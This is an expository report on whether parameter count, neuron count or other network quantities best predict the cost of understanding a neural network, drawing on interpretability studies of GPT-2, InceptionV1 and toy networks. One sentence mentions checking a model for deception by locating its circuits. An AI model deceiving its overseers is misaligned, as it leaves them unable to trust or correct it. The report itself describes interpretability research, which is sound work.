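# Which Network Quantity Best Predicts the Cost of Understanding a Model

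## Background: what is counted, and what the count should predict

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training. Engineers design the calculation, and the training process adjusts the numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Someone with a copy of the network can inspect every number and repeat every step of the arithmetic without understanding how the network arrives at its results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking the calculation apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines "understanding" practically, as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it more precisely.

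Understanding a network is slow work, and networks keep getting larger. To plan this work, researchers would like a quantity that predicts how much effort a given network will take. The five obvious candidates are the number of parameters, the number of neurons, the number of learned features, the number of circuits, and effective dimensionality. Effective dimensionality is a family of measures of how many independent directions a network actually uses in its weights or activations.

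### A network with nine parameters

As an invented example, a network with two neurons, A and B, takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs the distance between them. Neuron A computes max(0, x − y), neuron B computes max(0, y − x), and the output is A + B.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, here max(0, ·), which turns negative sums into zero. Neuron A has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0, and neuron B has weights −1 and 1 and bias 0. The output step multiplies each neuron's result by 1 and adds the products together with a bias of 0. The network's parameters are its weights and biases, including those equal to zero. This network has nine parameters: four input weights, two neuron biases, two output weights and one output bias. It has two neurons, since the output step applies no nonlinear function and is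 not counted as a neuron.

A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input. For x = 7 and y = 4, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = 4 and y = 7, the activations are 0 and 3. Activations change with the input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Larger networks stack many layers, with the outputs of one becoming the inputs of the next.

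A researcher can find out what neuron A does by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing which outputs become wrong. With A fixed at zero, the network still gives the right distance when y is larger, but gives 0 when x is larger. So A handles the cases where x is larger, and in a network with only two neurons, that fully explains its role.

### GPT-2 small

Many studies of real networks use GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how transformers work. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Every component takes this list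 as input and adds its result to it. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier position and bringing over a transformed, weighted mixture of the information there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains neurons, processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

A GPT-2 neuron differs from A and B mainly in size. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the neuron multiplies the incoming list by its input weights, adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function (a smooth relative of max(0, ·)) and adds the result back through its output weights. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, one bias and 768 output weights, for a total of 1,537 parameters.

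Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, adds up the whole model term by term. Grouped by component, with the neurons alongside, the count looks like this:

| Component | Parameters | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (50,257 tokens × 768) | 38,597,376 | 0 |
| Position embeddings (1,024 positions × 768) | 786,432 | 0 |
| Attention (12 layers × 12 heads) | 28,348,416 | 0 |
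| MLPs (12 layers × 3,072 neurons) | 56,669,184 | 36,864 |
| Layer norms (rescaling steps) | 38,400 | 0 |
| Total | 124,439,808 | 36,864 |

The embeddings are lookup tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of 768 numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* rounds the total to 124 million. The online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* shows that the exact total depends on a design choice. The model uses the same token table to take tokens in and to produce its predictions. A version with a second copy of the table would behave identically but have 163,037,184 parameters.

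The neuron count also depends on a convention. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common one, which multiplies the number of layers by the width of the MLP. For GPT-2 small, this gives 12 × 3,072 neurons, and more than half of the parameters are in components that have no neurons under this convention.

The same paper lists the dimensions of much larger models, which show why the choice of predictor matters. Mistral Large, with about 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers of 28,672 neurons, or roughly 2.5 million neurons in total. It has about 990 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only about 68 times as many neurons. If the cost of understanding GPT-2 small were known, scaling it by parameters would give an estimate for Mistral Large more than fourteen times the one from scaling by neurons. Both estimates assume that cost grows in proportion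 to the count, which may not be true.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Neurons A and B each have one function, but neurons in trained networks often have several, and a single neuron may respond strongly to seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, attention heads and whole layers are poor units for dividing a network into parts, and many researchers now look for features instead.

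A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. The representation is usually a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features if their directions in the plane are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a cut-off at zero identifies the right feature. If all three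 are present at once, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together, but it makes the first neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for all the features.

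To separate overlapping features, researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a model's activations. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, is a candidate feature that may not match a real one. SAEs have produced millions of latents from language models, many with clearer meanings than single neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may be illusory or have no causal role.

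A circuit is a subset of the network's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The components may be either attention heads and MLPs or features, and the two choices give different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Three things called understanding

Reports that somebody has "explained" a network can mean very different amounts of work.

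The narrowest kind of project explains one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144, that in effect finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They checked the circuit by ablating everything outside it. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average value, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which but keeps the grammar.

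*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the two halves of such an explanation the "what" (the algorithm) and the "where" (its location in the network), and Wang and colleagues supply both. But their account covers only attention heads. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task, and it is still unclear what those MLPs contribute. Several of the 26 heads also do other work on other text. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) objects more generally that researchers almost never care about one well-defined behaviour for its own sake. They want to know what the system would do in untested settings.

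A second kind of project labels every part. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models. Human descriptions scored better than GPT-4's, and when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's more strictly, even the most confident ones had high error rates.

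Better labels alone would not close the gap, because they don't describe how the parts combine. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied sentences in which the model has to produce a later year than the one it has just seen. Even within a single MLP, many of the 3,072 neurons contribute to the comparison, and only the sum of their contributions gives the answer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) argues that a full explanation has to cover how parts combine across all layers, where the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small there are about 7 × 10^41 ways to pick one neuron from each of the 12 layers. Most of those paths surely do nothing of interest, but labels alone don't identify the ones that matter.

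The third and strictest standard requires an explanation of all the network's performance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses this standard. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, an explanation must provide a way to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. ARC judges whether an explanation is complete using a tally in bits that it calls surprise accounting. The largest network in the collection that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands by this standard has 32 parameters. ARC has not fully understood the next largest one it worked on seriously, which has 432. In this report, "full understanding" always means understanding by this third standard.

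Every neuron in GPT-2 XL thus has a label, one behaviour of GPT-2 small is fairly well explained, and a network with 432 parameters is still not fully understood. A quantity may predict the cost of one of these projects well and another badly. The cost of labelling neurons depends on how many there are, but that number is a poor guide to the cost of explaining everything they do together.

### What the work costs, and where the effort goes

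Understanding a model takes human hours, computation and money. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and compute among the practical burdens of mechanistic analysis, along with complicated experiments and slow iteration. One resource can often replace another. If a person needed ten minutes to study and label each neuron, an assumed but plausible rate, the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small would take about three working years, and the 307,200 of GPT-2 XL more than twenty-five. OpenAI used GPT-4 for this job, which replaced most of those hours with computation. Money pays for both, so it is the natural unit for a budget, but it is a poor unit for comparing studies from different years because the price of computation changes quickly. Hours are also an imperfect unit, because someone who has already analyzed five similar networks gets more done in an hour than a beginner does.

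The length of a finished explanation is different from the work of finding it, and this distinction causes more confusion than the choice of unit.

An explanation of GPT-2 small that is longer than the model itself, about 498 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, has not simplified anything. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding to compression. In their view, a good explanation uses the regularities in a system to describe it in fewer bits. They add that shortness is not enough, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it. They also point out that every network comes with a trivial complete explanation, the full record of its arithmetic, which takes no effort to find but is enormous and teaches nobody anything.

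Finding a short explanation has no comparable limit. Stating which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to a circuit takes 144 yes-or-no answers, but there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible combinations of answers. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output instead of trying them all. They looked first for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. But when they ablated the three heads that do most of the name copying, other heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name weakened by only about 5%. A researcher who relied on that experiment alone would have badly underestimated the three most important heads.

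ARC's 432-parameter network also shows that knowing a compact, intelligible method for a task is different from knowing the method a particular network uses. The trained network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do, and used the idea behind them to build a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the hand-built one.

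Most of the hours spent understanding a model seem to go into searching for an explanation, and that search can take many hours even for a small network. Parameter count therefore probably doesn't give even an upper limit on the effort required, though it would if effort depended only on the explanation's length.

### Four tests for a predictor

A useful predictor has to be measurable before the work of understanding the model is done. Anyone can look up how many parameters and neurons a model has in its configuration file within a minute. Counting its latents requires first training an SAE, which is already part of that work, and counting its circuits requires finding them. A quantity that needs some analysis could still be useful if a small sample, analyzed with little effort, gave a good estimate of the whole.

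The predictor should also stay the same when someone rewrites the network without changing its function. For example, we can add a third neuron to the distance network, with input weights of 0 and a bias of −1. Its sum is always −1, so it never fires. With an output weight for the new neuron, the network now has thirteen parameters, but it computes exactly what it did before. It is no harder to understand for anyone who glances at the new weights, so a predictor that rises by half in response is measuring padding.

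Other rewrites change the weights but not the counts. For example, doubling neuron A's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's output the same. ARC uses this kind of rescaling to tidy up its networks before studying them, but it can change any measure that depends on the size of the weights.

To be fair, this test should cover only rewrites that leave the steps of the computation essentially unchanged, such as those involving dead neurons, duplicate tables or changes of scale. If x and y are restricted to whole numbers from 0 to 99, a table with 10,000 entries gives the same distances as the two neurons. But the table is a different mechanism, so an explanation of one would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the two cases by asking whether an explanation matches a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

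Within one family of networks, the predictor should rise as the measured effort rises. Testing this requires explanations of the same kind and quality at each size, and a record of the effort each one took. GPT-2 looks like a good family for the test because it has one basic design in four sizes, from 124 million to 1,558 million parameters, but it lacks those explanations and records. ARC's networks come closer because ARC applied a single standard to all of them. ARC explained the 10-parameter network by checking cases one at a time, needed approximate symmetries to explain the 32-parameter network, and is stuck on the 432-parameter network. Effort clearly rises with parameter count across these networks, but the number of neurons (2, 4, 16) and the number of inputs (2, 3, 10) rise too, so we cannot tell which kind of growth made the work harder.

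Last, the predictor should work across architectures. Suppose a team has worked out its hours per neuron on GPT-2 and wants to use the figure for other models. ARC's 432-parameter network is recurrent and applies the same 16 neurons at each of its ten inputs, so a researcher has 16 neurons to describe but 160 activations to follow, and it is not obvious which number to use. Some recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Most of the parameters are unused for any given token, but somebody who wants to understand the whole model still has to study them. A predictor that doesn't work across architectures may still be useful for comparing models within one design, but it would be risky to use it to estimate the hours needed for an unfamiliar model.

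## Parameter count

Once a network's design is fixed, its parameters determine everything it computes, so a full explanation has to account for what they do, whether or not it mentions them one by one. To predict the effort of understanding a network from its parameter count, we also have to assume that parameters carry, at least on average, information that an explanation can't leave out, and that effort grows with the length of the explanation. The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers can spend a long time searching for a short explanation.

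### Neurons with more inputs

Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) proposed that developers should understand the internal mechanisms of a powerful AI system before they deploy it. In the comments, Rohin Shah doubted that they would have the resources to do so. When Filan discussed the effort in terms of neurons, Shah replied that he would use parameters by default. He argued that a neuron with a larger input has more parameters and should be harder to understand.

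Neuron A in the distance network has two input weights, while a neuron in GPT-2 small has 768. A neuron count ignores this difference. But extra inputs make a neuron harder to understand only if their weights differ in ways that matter. A neuron that takes the plain average of 768 inputs is about as easy to describe as one that averages two. Shah's argument therefore depends on whether typical weights carry separate information. Later experiments have partly measured this.

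Even if parameter count is the right input, the cost might not grow in proportion to it. Shah thought it would in the best case, where a network divides into neat modules that researchers can study one at a time. He expected faster growth, because he doubted people would easily recognize the modules even where they existed. Another participant quoted the researcher Wei Dai, who feared that a human-level system would have too many interacting modules for any team to understand. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 100 modules form 4,950, so ten times as many modules means 110 times as many possible pairwise interactions. Filan was more hopeful, partly because he was researching ways to train networks to be modular.

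### Training costs and understanding costs

Shah and Filan also compared the work needed to understand a network with the compute needed to train it. Filan used two results from a paper on language models, which reported that a model's error falls as C^−0.05 when only the training compute C limits it, and as N^−0.08 when only the number of parameters N does. Setting the two equal gives C^0.05 = N^0.08, so C grows as N^1.6. Filan said that this step was "not at all obvious", though Shah found the result reasonable. If it holds, a network with ten times the parameters takes about 40 times as much compute to train. The work needed to understand each parameter could then increase as networks grew without the total growing faster than training compute.

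The link between size and training cost has weakened since then, because developers often train fairly small models for a very long time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Shah roughly estimated the cost of understanding a model, rather than how that cost grows. He guessed that researchers had spent ten person-years trying to understand one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, this comes to $2.5 million. Training such a classifier cost about $50, so understanding it was 50,000 times as expensive. He noted that counting developers' time as a training cost might halve this ratio, counting trials of different training settings might halve it again, and counting data collection might reduce it tenfold. Together, these corrections would leave a ratio of 1,250.

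Earlier in the exchange Shah had used a ratio of 100, which he admitted he had "pulled out of nowhere". In *The Precipice we're standing at*, an April 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, he welcomed numerical estimates of AI risk "even if they're completely made up", because they make it easier to find the important disagreements.

If the cost of understanding grows in proportion to the parameter count N, which is the best case, and the cost of training grows as N^1.6, the ratio of the first to the second shrinks as N^0.6. By his figures that ratio starts at 1,250, so the two costs would meet at a network about 145,000 times larger than the classifier, where each would be about $360 billion. Favourable growth rates alone would therefore do little to close the gap for any network that a company could plausibly build.

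The starting figure is probably too high. Filan objected that the people who studied the classifier had also been learning what to look for, so studying the next one should cost less. But Shah thought they were only "maybe getting close" to a mechanistic understanding, so the $2.5 million may not have produced a finished explanation. The estimate also comes from a single network, so it can't show how cost changes with size, and it would be the same if neurons or features drove the cost instead of parameters.

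### A manual as long as the model

Another argument for parameter count is that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. A reader made this argument in the comments on Lee Sharkey's research agenda *Sparsify* (2024). A model that takes up 10 terabytes might need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or around ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*.

The reasoning resembles a basic result about compression. An explanation that let someone predict everything a network does could replace the network. It would in effect be a compressed copy, and no compression method can reliably shrink a file below the amount of information in it.

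The reader suggested that human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100. Its writers could state that part of a network recognizes French, for example, without explaining what French is. The manual would still be as long as 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. At fifteen hours a copy, one person would need about 750 working years to read it, not counting the time to write it. The reader also suggested that nobody might need to write the whole manual if a tool could produce the relevant pages on request.

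Sharkey accepted the estimate of 10 terabytes but replied that the accuracy needed depends on the explanation's purpose. Checking a model for deception might only require finding the circuits involved and detecting when they are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. For a 10-terabyte model, this is 10 megabytes, or ten copies of *Moby-Dick*. Other purposes, such as developing methods that keep working when further training changes the model, might require explaining nearly all of it. He also expected AI systems to do much of the work. The reader agreed that this was plausible, but pointed out that an explanation could still be enormous even if it was small relative to the model.

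Sharkey's reply limits the argument to full understanding. For a narrower purpose, the length of the relevant part of the description may have little to do with the model's size, and most of the effort may go into finding the right 0.0001%.

His later work keeps the idea of description length but changes the unit. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he discusses a method that splits a network's parameters into components, seeking the shortest description of the network's mechanisms. If the method works on large models, researchers will want to count these components, each spread over many parameters.

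A more radical objection is that the number of small parts may be irrelevant. An engine contains about 10^23 gas molecules, yet engineers describe the gas well with its temperature and pressure. Neural networks may have similar regularities that nobody has found yet. But gas molecules are interchangeable, unlike weights. The manual argument requires weights to differ in ways that affect the network's behaviour, which experiments can test.

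### How much a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a language model can store. They invented people, chose their details at random and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. Because they had made up the facts, they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

A choice between n equally likely options carries log2(n) bits. Each invented person has one of 67,200 birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0), plus one of two pronouns (1 bit). The city where the person works adds no bits because the employer determines it. The total is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

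Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the number of people and the size of the model, and used the accuracy of the model's answers to work out the minimum information it must have stored. Well-trained models consistently reached about 2 bits per parameter. The result held for models of different widths and depths, and for several kinds of synthetic data.

At that rate, a model as large as GPT-2 small could store 249 million bits. Recording which of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 6.6 bits per person, bringing the total to roughly 54 bits per person. The model could therefore hold about 4.6 million biographies.

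A complete explanation of this imaginary model would have two parts. One would describe how the model takes a name, finds the stored details and puts them into a sentence. Discovering that mechanism might take years, but the description would probably be much the same for one million people as for four million. The other part would be a table of people, which a researcher could produce by asking the model about each name. The table would account for nearly all of the length and very little of the intellectual work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that parameters carry information, but it also shows that a count of bits can be a misleading predictor of effort.

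Morris and colleagues got a higher figure by training GPT-style models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by memorizing them. They measured memorization by treating each model as a compression program. Suppose a random string contains 110 bits of information, and a trained model predicts it well enough to encode it in 30. The model has then memorized 80 bits of the string. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset and kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

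In experiments with real text, models memorized until they ran out of room and then started to replace memorized details with general patterns. A bit that helps store a reusable pattern may be much harder to explain than one that helps store somebody's birthday, but a measurement of capacity counts the two equally.

The number of bits stored per parameter also varies a good deal between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding 2 to 4 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 in a similar experiment with small transformers. Storage in that experiment still grew roughly linearly with parameter count.

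Some of the variation comes from decisions about what to count. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. The highest reading for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, though the true capacity may be higher. With the largest dataset, the reading for a smaller model was zero, because the measure counted only strings that the model could encode in fewer than 704 bits. Its adapter had still learned the overall statistics of random text, which reduced the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random string from 1,068 to about 840.

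Capacity is also a maximum, and a model with the same parameter count may store much less. When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, storage in Allen-Zhu and Li's models fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

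### Rounding weights and removing them

If parameters contained nothing superfluous, any loss of detail in the weights would damage the network. Engineers routinely test this when they shrink models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits, and pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained models to 8 bits each and found no loss of stored knowledge, even in models at the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss suggests that training doesn't store it in a form that survives such coarse rounding.

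Morris and colleagues varied the training precision instead. Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83, so using 16 more bits for each parameter added about a third of a bit of memory.

For a model with GPT-2 small's 124,439,808 parameters, these figures give very different sizes:

| What we count | Bits per parameter | Total |
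|---|---|---|
| Weights as four-byte numbers | 32 | 498 MB |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 124 MB |
| Random strings, at Morris and colleagues' rate | 3.6 | 56 MB |
| Facts, at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate | 2 | 31 MB |
| Facts left after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 11 MB |

File size is therefore a poor guide to the length of an explanation. If the 10-terabyte model in the manual argument uses 16 bits per weight, it has 5 trillion parameters. If each can store 2 to 3.6 bits of information, they could hold between 1.25 and 2.25 terabytes. The manual would shrink to between an eighth and a quarter of its supposed length, which is still more than a million copies of *Moby-Dick*.

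Quantization shows that weights have more digits than necessary, but it leaves the number of weights unchanged. Pruning removes weights, so it is more relevant to parameter count. Networks often keep most of their accuracy after engineers prune a large share of their weights, especially if they are trained a little more afterwards. In that case, many of the weights were not needed for the task.

Pruning shortens a network's description by less than the fraction of weights removed, because the description also has to record which weights are left. If a layer has a million 16-bit weights and 90% are removed, the remaining 100,000 take 1.6 million bits, and recording their positions takes about 470,000 more. The description shrinks to 13% of its original length rather than 10%.

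It isn't clear that a researcher saves effort in the same proportion, either. Neurons with fewer inputs should be easier to study, by Shah's argument. But further training can change how the network works, so an explanation of the pruned network might be false of the original. Somebody who can choose which network to deploy can prune first and explain the result, but that isn't an option when the model is already in use.

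### Parameter count and the four tests

Anyone who has a model can look up its parameter count in advance. Companies often keep the figure secret, but outsiders can estimate it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how many facts a model knows, then uses the relationship between knowledge and size to infer the parameter count.

Parameter count is a weak predictor in one respect, because it can change when someone rewrites a network without changing how it works. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect the count, but padding increases it. A researcher could remove obvious padding, such as dead neurons and duplicate tables, before counting. Less obvious redundancy is harder to correct for, because the amount found by pruning and rounding experiments depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose.

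Within one family, models with more parameters store more information. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found a nearly linear trend. There is much less evidence about the effort needed to understand a model. Shah and Filan had no data on how hours grow with size, and Shah's dollar figures come from a single classifier. Some tiny networks have resisted explanation, and models of equal size can be harder or easier to understand, so difficulty probably depends on more than size.

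Parameter count predicts how much a model stores more consistently across architectures than one might expect. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, with enough training, GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter, as did models with no MLP layers. An estimate based on neuron count would be zero for a model without MLPs. With less training, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less per parameter than GPT-2.

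In the same study, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per parameter was only about 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. A storage rate measured on one design is a fair guide to another, but it would be a mistake to carry over the hours of explanation needed per parameter in the same way. A billion-parameter model that stores invented biographies and one of the same size that plays chess might hold similar numbers of bits, but the chess model would probably take far longer to explain.

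## Neuron count

Engineers set the number of neurons when they design a network, so neurons, unlike SAE latents, can be studied as soon as training ends. A researcher can find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and read from its output weights what it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Neurons are also arguably natural parts of a network, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

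Neurons were therefore the obvious first unit for estimating effort:

cost of understanding = number of neurons × cost per neuron

Neuron count works as a predictor if the average neuron takes about the same effort to understand in every network. That would be plausible if each neuron had one meaning that a researcher could find, describe and check. Neuron count also leaves out the work of finding out what neurons do together.

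### Ten curve detectors

The effort needed to understand a neuron depends heavily on how good the explanation has to be. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. The team understood the basics at first glance and expected to finish in a week, but the work took months.

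Most of that time went into ruling out other explanations. The team generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves even when the team also optimized them to vary. They drew artificial curves and corners and measured the neurons' response to each. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. For the neuron they studied most closely, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves that he had missed.

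*Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then used the same ideas to build curve detectors by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to test curves much as the learned ones did, which is unusually strong evidence that the explanation was right.

If "months" means three months of one person's full-time work, or about 500 hours, each of the ten neurons took about 50 hours. At that rate, the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small would take more than 900 working years. This estimate is probably too high, because the ten neurons are rotated versions of one another, so explaining one explains much of the rest, and because some of the methods also work on other neurons.

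Even so, the neurons didn't cover everything the layer detects. The ten curve neurons left gaps in the range of angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find more curve detectors that fill them.

### Descriptions by the hundred thousand

Language models have too many neurons for anyone to spend 50 hours on each, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to label GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. GPT-4 read passages of text marked with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what made the neuron fire. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. The description's score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relationship.

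Suppose a neuron fires only on "Tuesday" in "The meeting on Tuesday lasted hours". The description "days of the week" predicts high activation on "Tuesday" alone, and scores 1. The description "words about time" predicts equally high activation on "hours", which lowers the score to 0.63.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. The method also worked worse on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. If so, describing each neuron equally well takes more work as models grow. But the low scores partly reflect GPT-4's limits, since more capable explainer models scored higher, as did GPT-4 when it looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

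Even a perfect score would not show what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences.

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, got much better results a year later. They labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describing positive and negative activations separately because neurons in this model can have both. For each description, they generated 25 candidates and kept the one that best predicted the activations. The model that wrote the descriptions cost $15,951 and the computers that scored them cost $5,174, a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron.

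On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The scoring model had trained on similar automated descriptions, so it may have favoured them. With a general-purpose scorer, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so one person would need nearly 14 working years to describe just one sign of every neuron. Generating more candidate descriptions raised scores by less and less, so generating even more with the same method wouldn't have produced near-perfect descriptions.

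By November 2026, researchers were using AI agents that run experiments on neurons before describing them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used this method on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

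Random text is a fairly easy comparison, and both tests used ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations.

### A neuron with several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose a researcher needs two minutes to collect a neuron's strongest examples and four more to describe and check each meaning. A curve detector, which has one meaning, then takes six minutes, the cat-and-car neuron takes ten, and a neuron with five meanings takes 22. For a network with N neurons and M meanings in total, the work takes 2N + 4M minutes. N is in the configuration file, but nobody knows M until they have studied the neurons. For GPT-2 small,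 the total would be about 3,700 hours if the average neuron had one meaning and 13,500 hours if it had five.

Rare meanings also take many examples to find. If cars make up half of a neuron's strong examples, five random examples have a 97% chance of including at least one car. If cars make up only 1%, it takes 299 examples to reach a 95% chance. Tigges and colleagues found one such neuron, which mainly handles Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

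Explaining a neuron with several meanings takes extra work even when the process is automated. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to propose broad explanations, break them into simple parts, group the parts into distinct meanings and revise each description against the neuron's activations. A neuron with more meanings needs more of this revision.

Researchers now disagree about how common such neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and others misread the early evidence. In his view, most of the apparently arbitrary mixtures came from networks extending one idea to related cases. He blames InceptionV1's design for much of the remaining confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same.

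Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of this argument by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, referring to John the Ripper in the first and the Gospel's author in the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others. If that is generally true, M is close to N and the simple formula is reasonable for a short account of each neuron.

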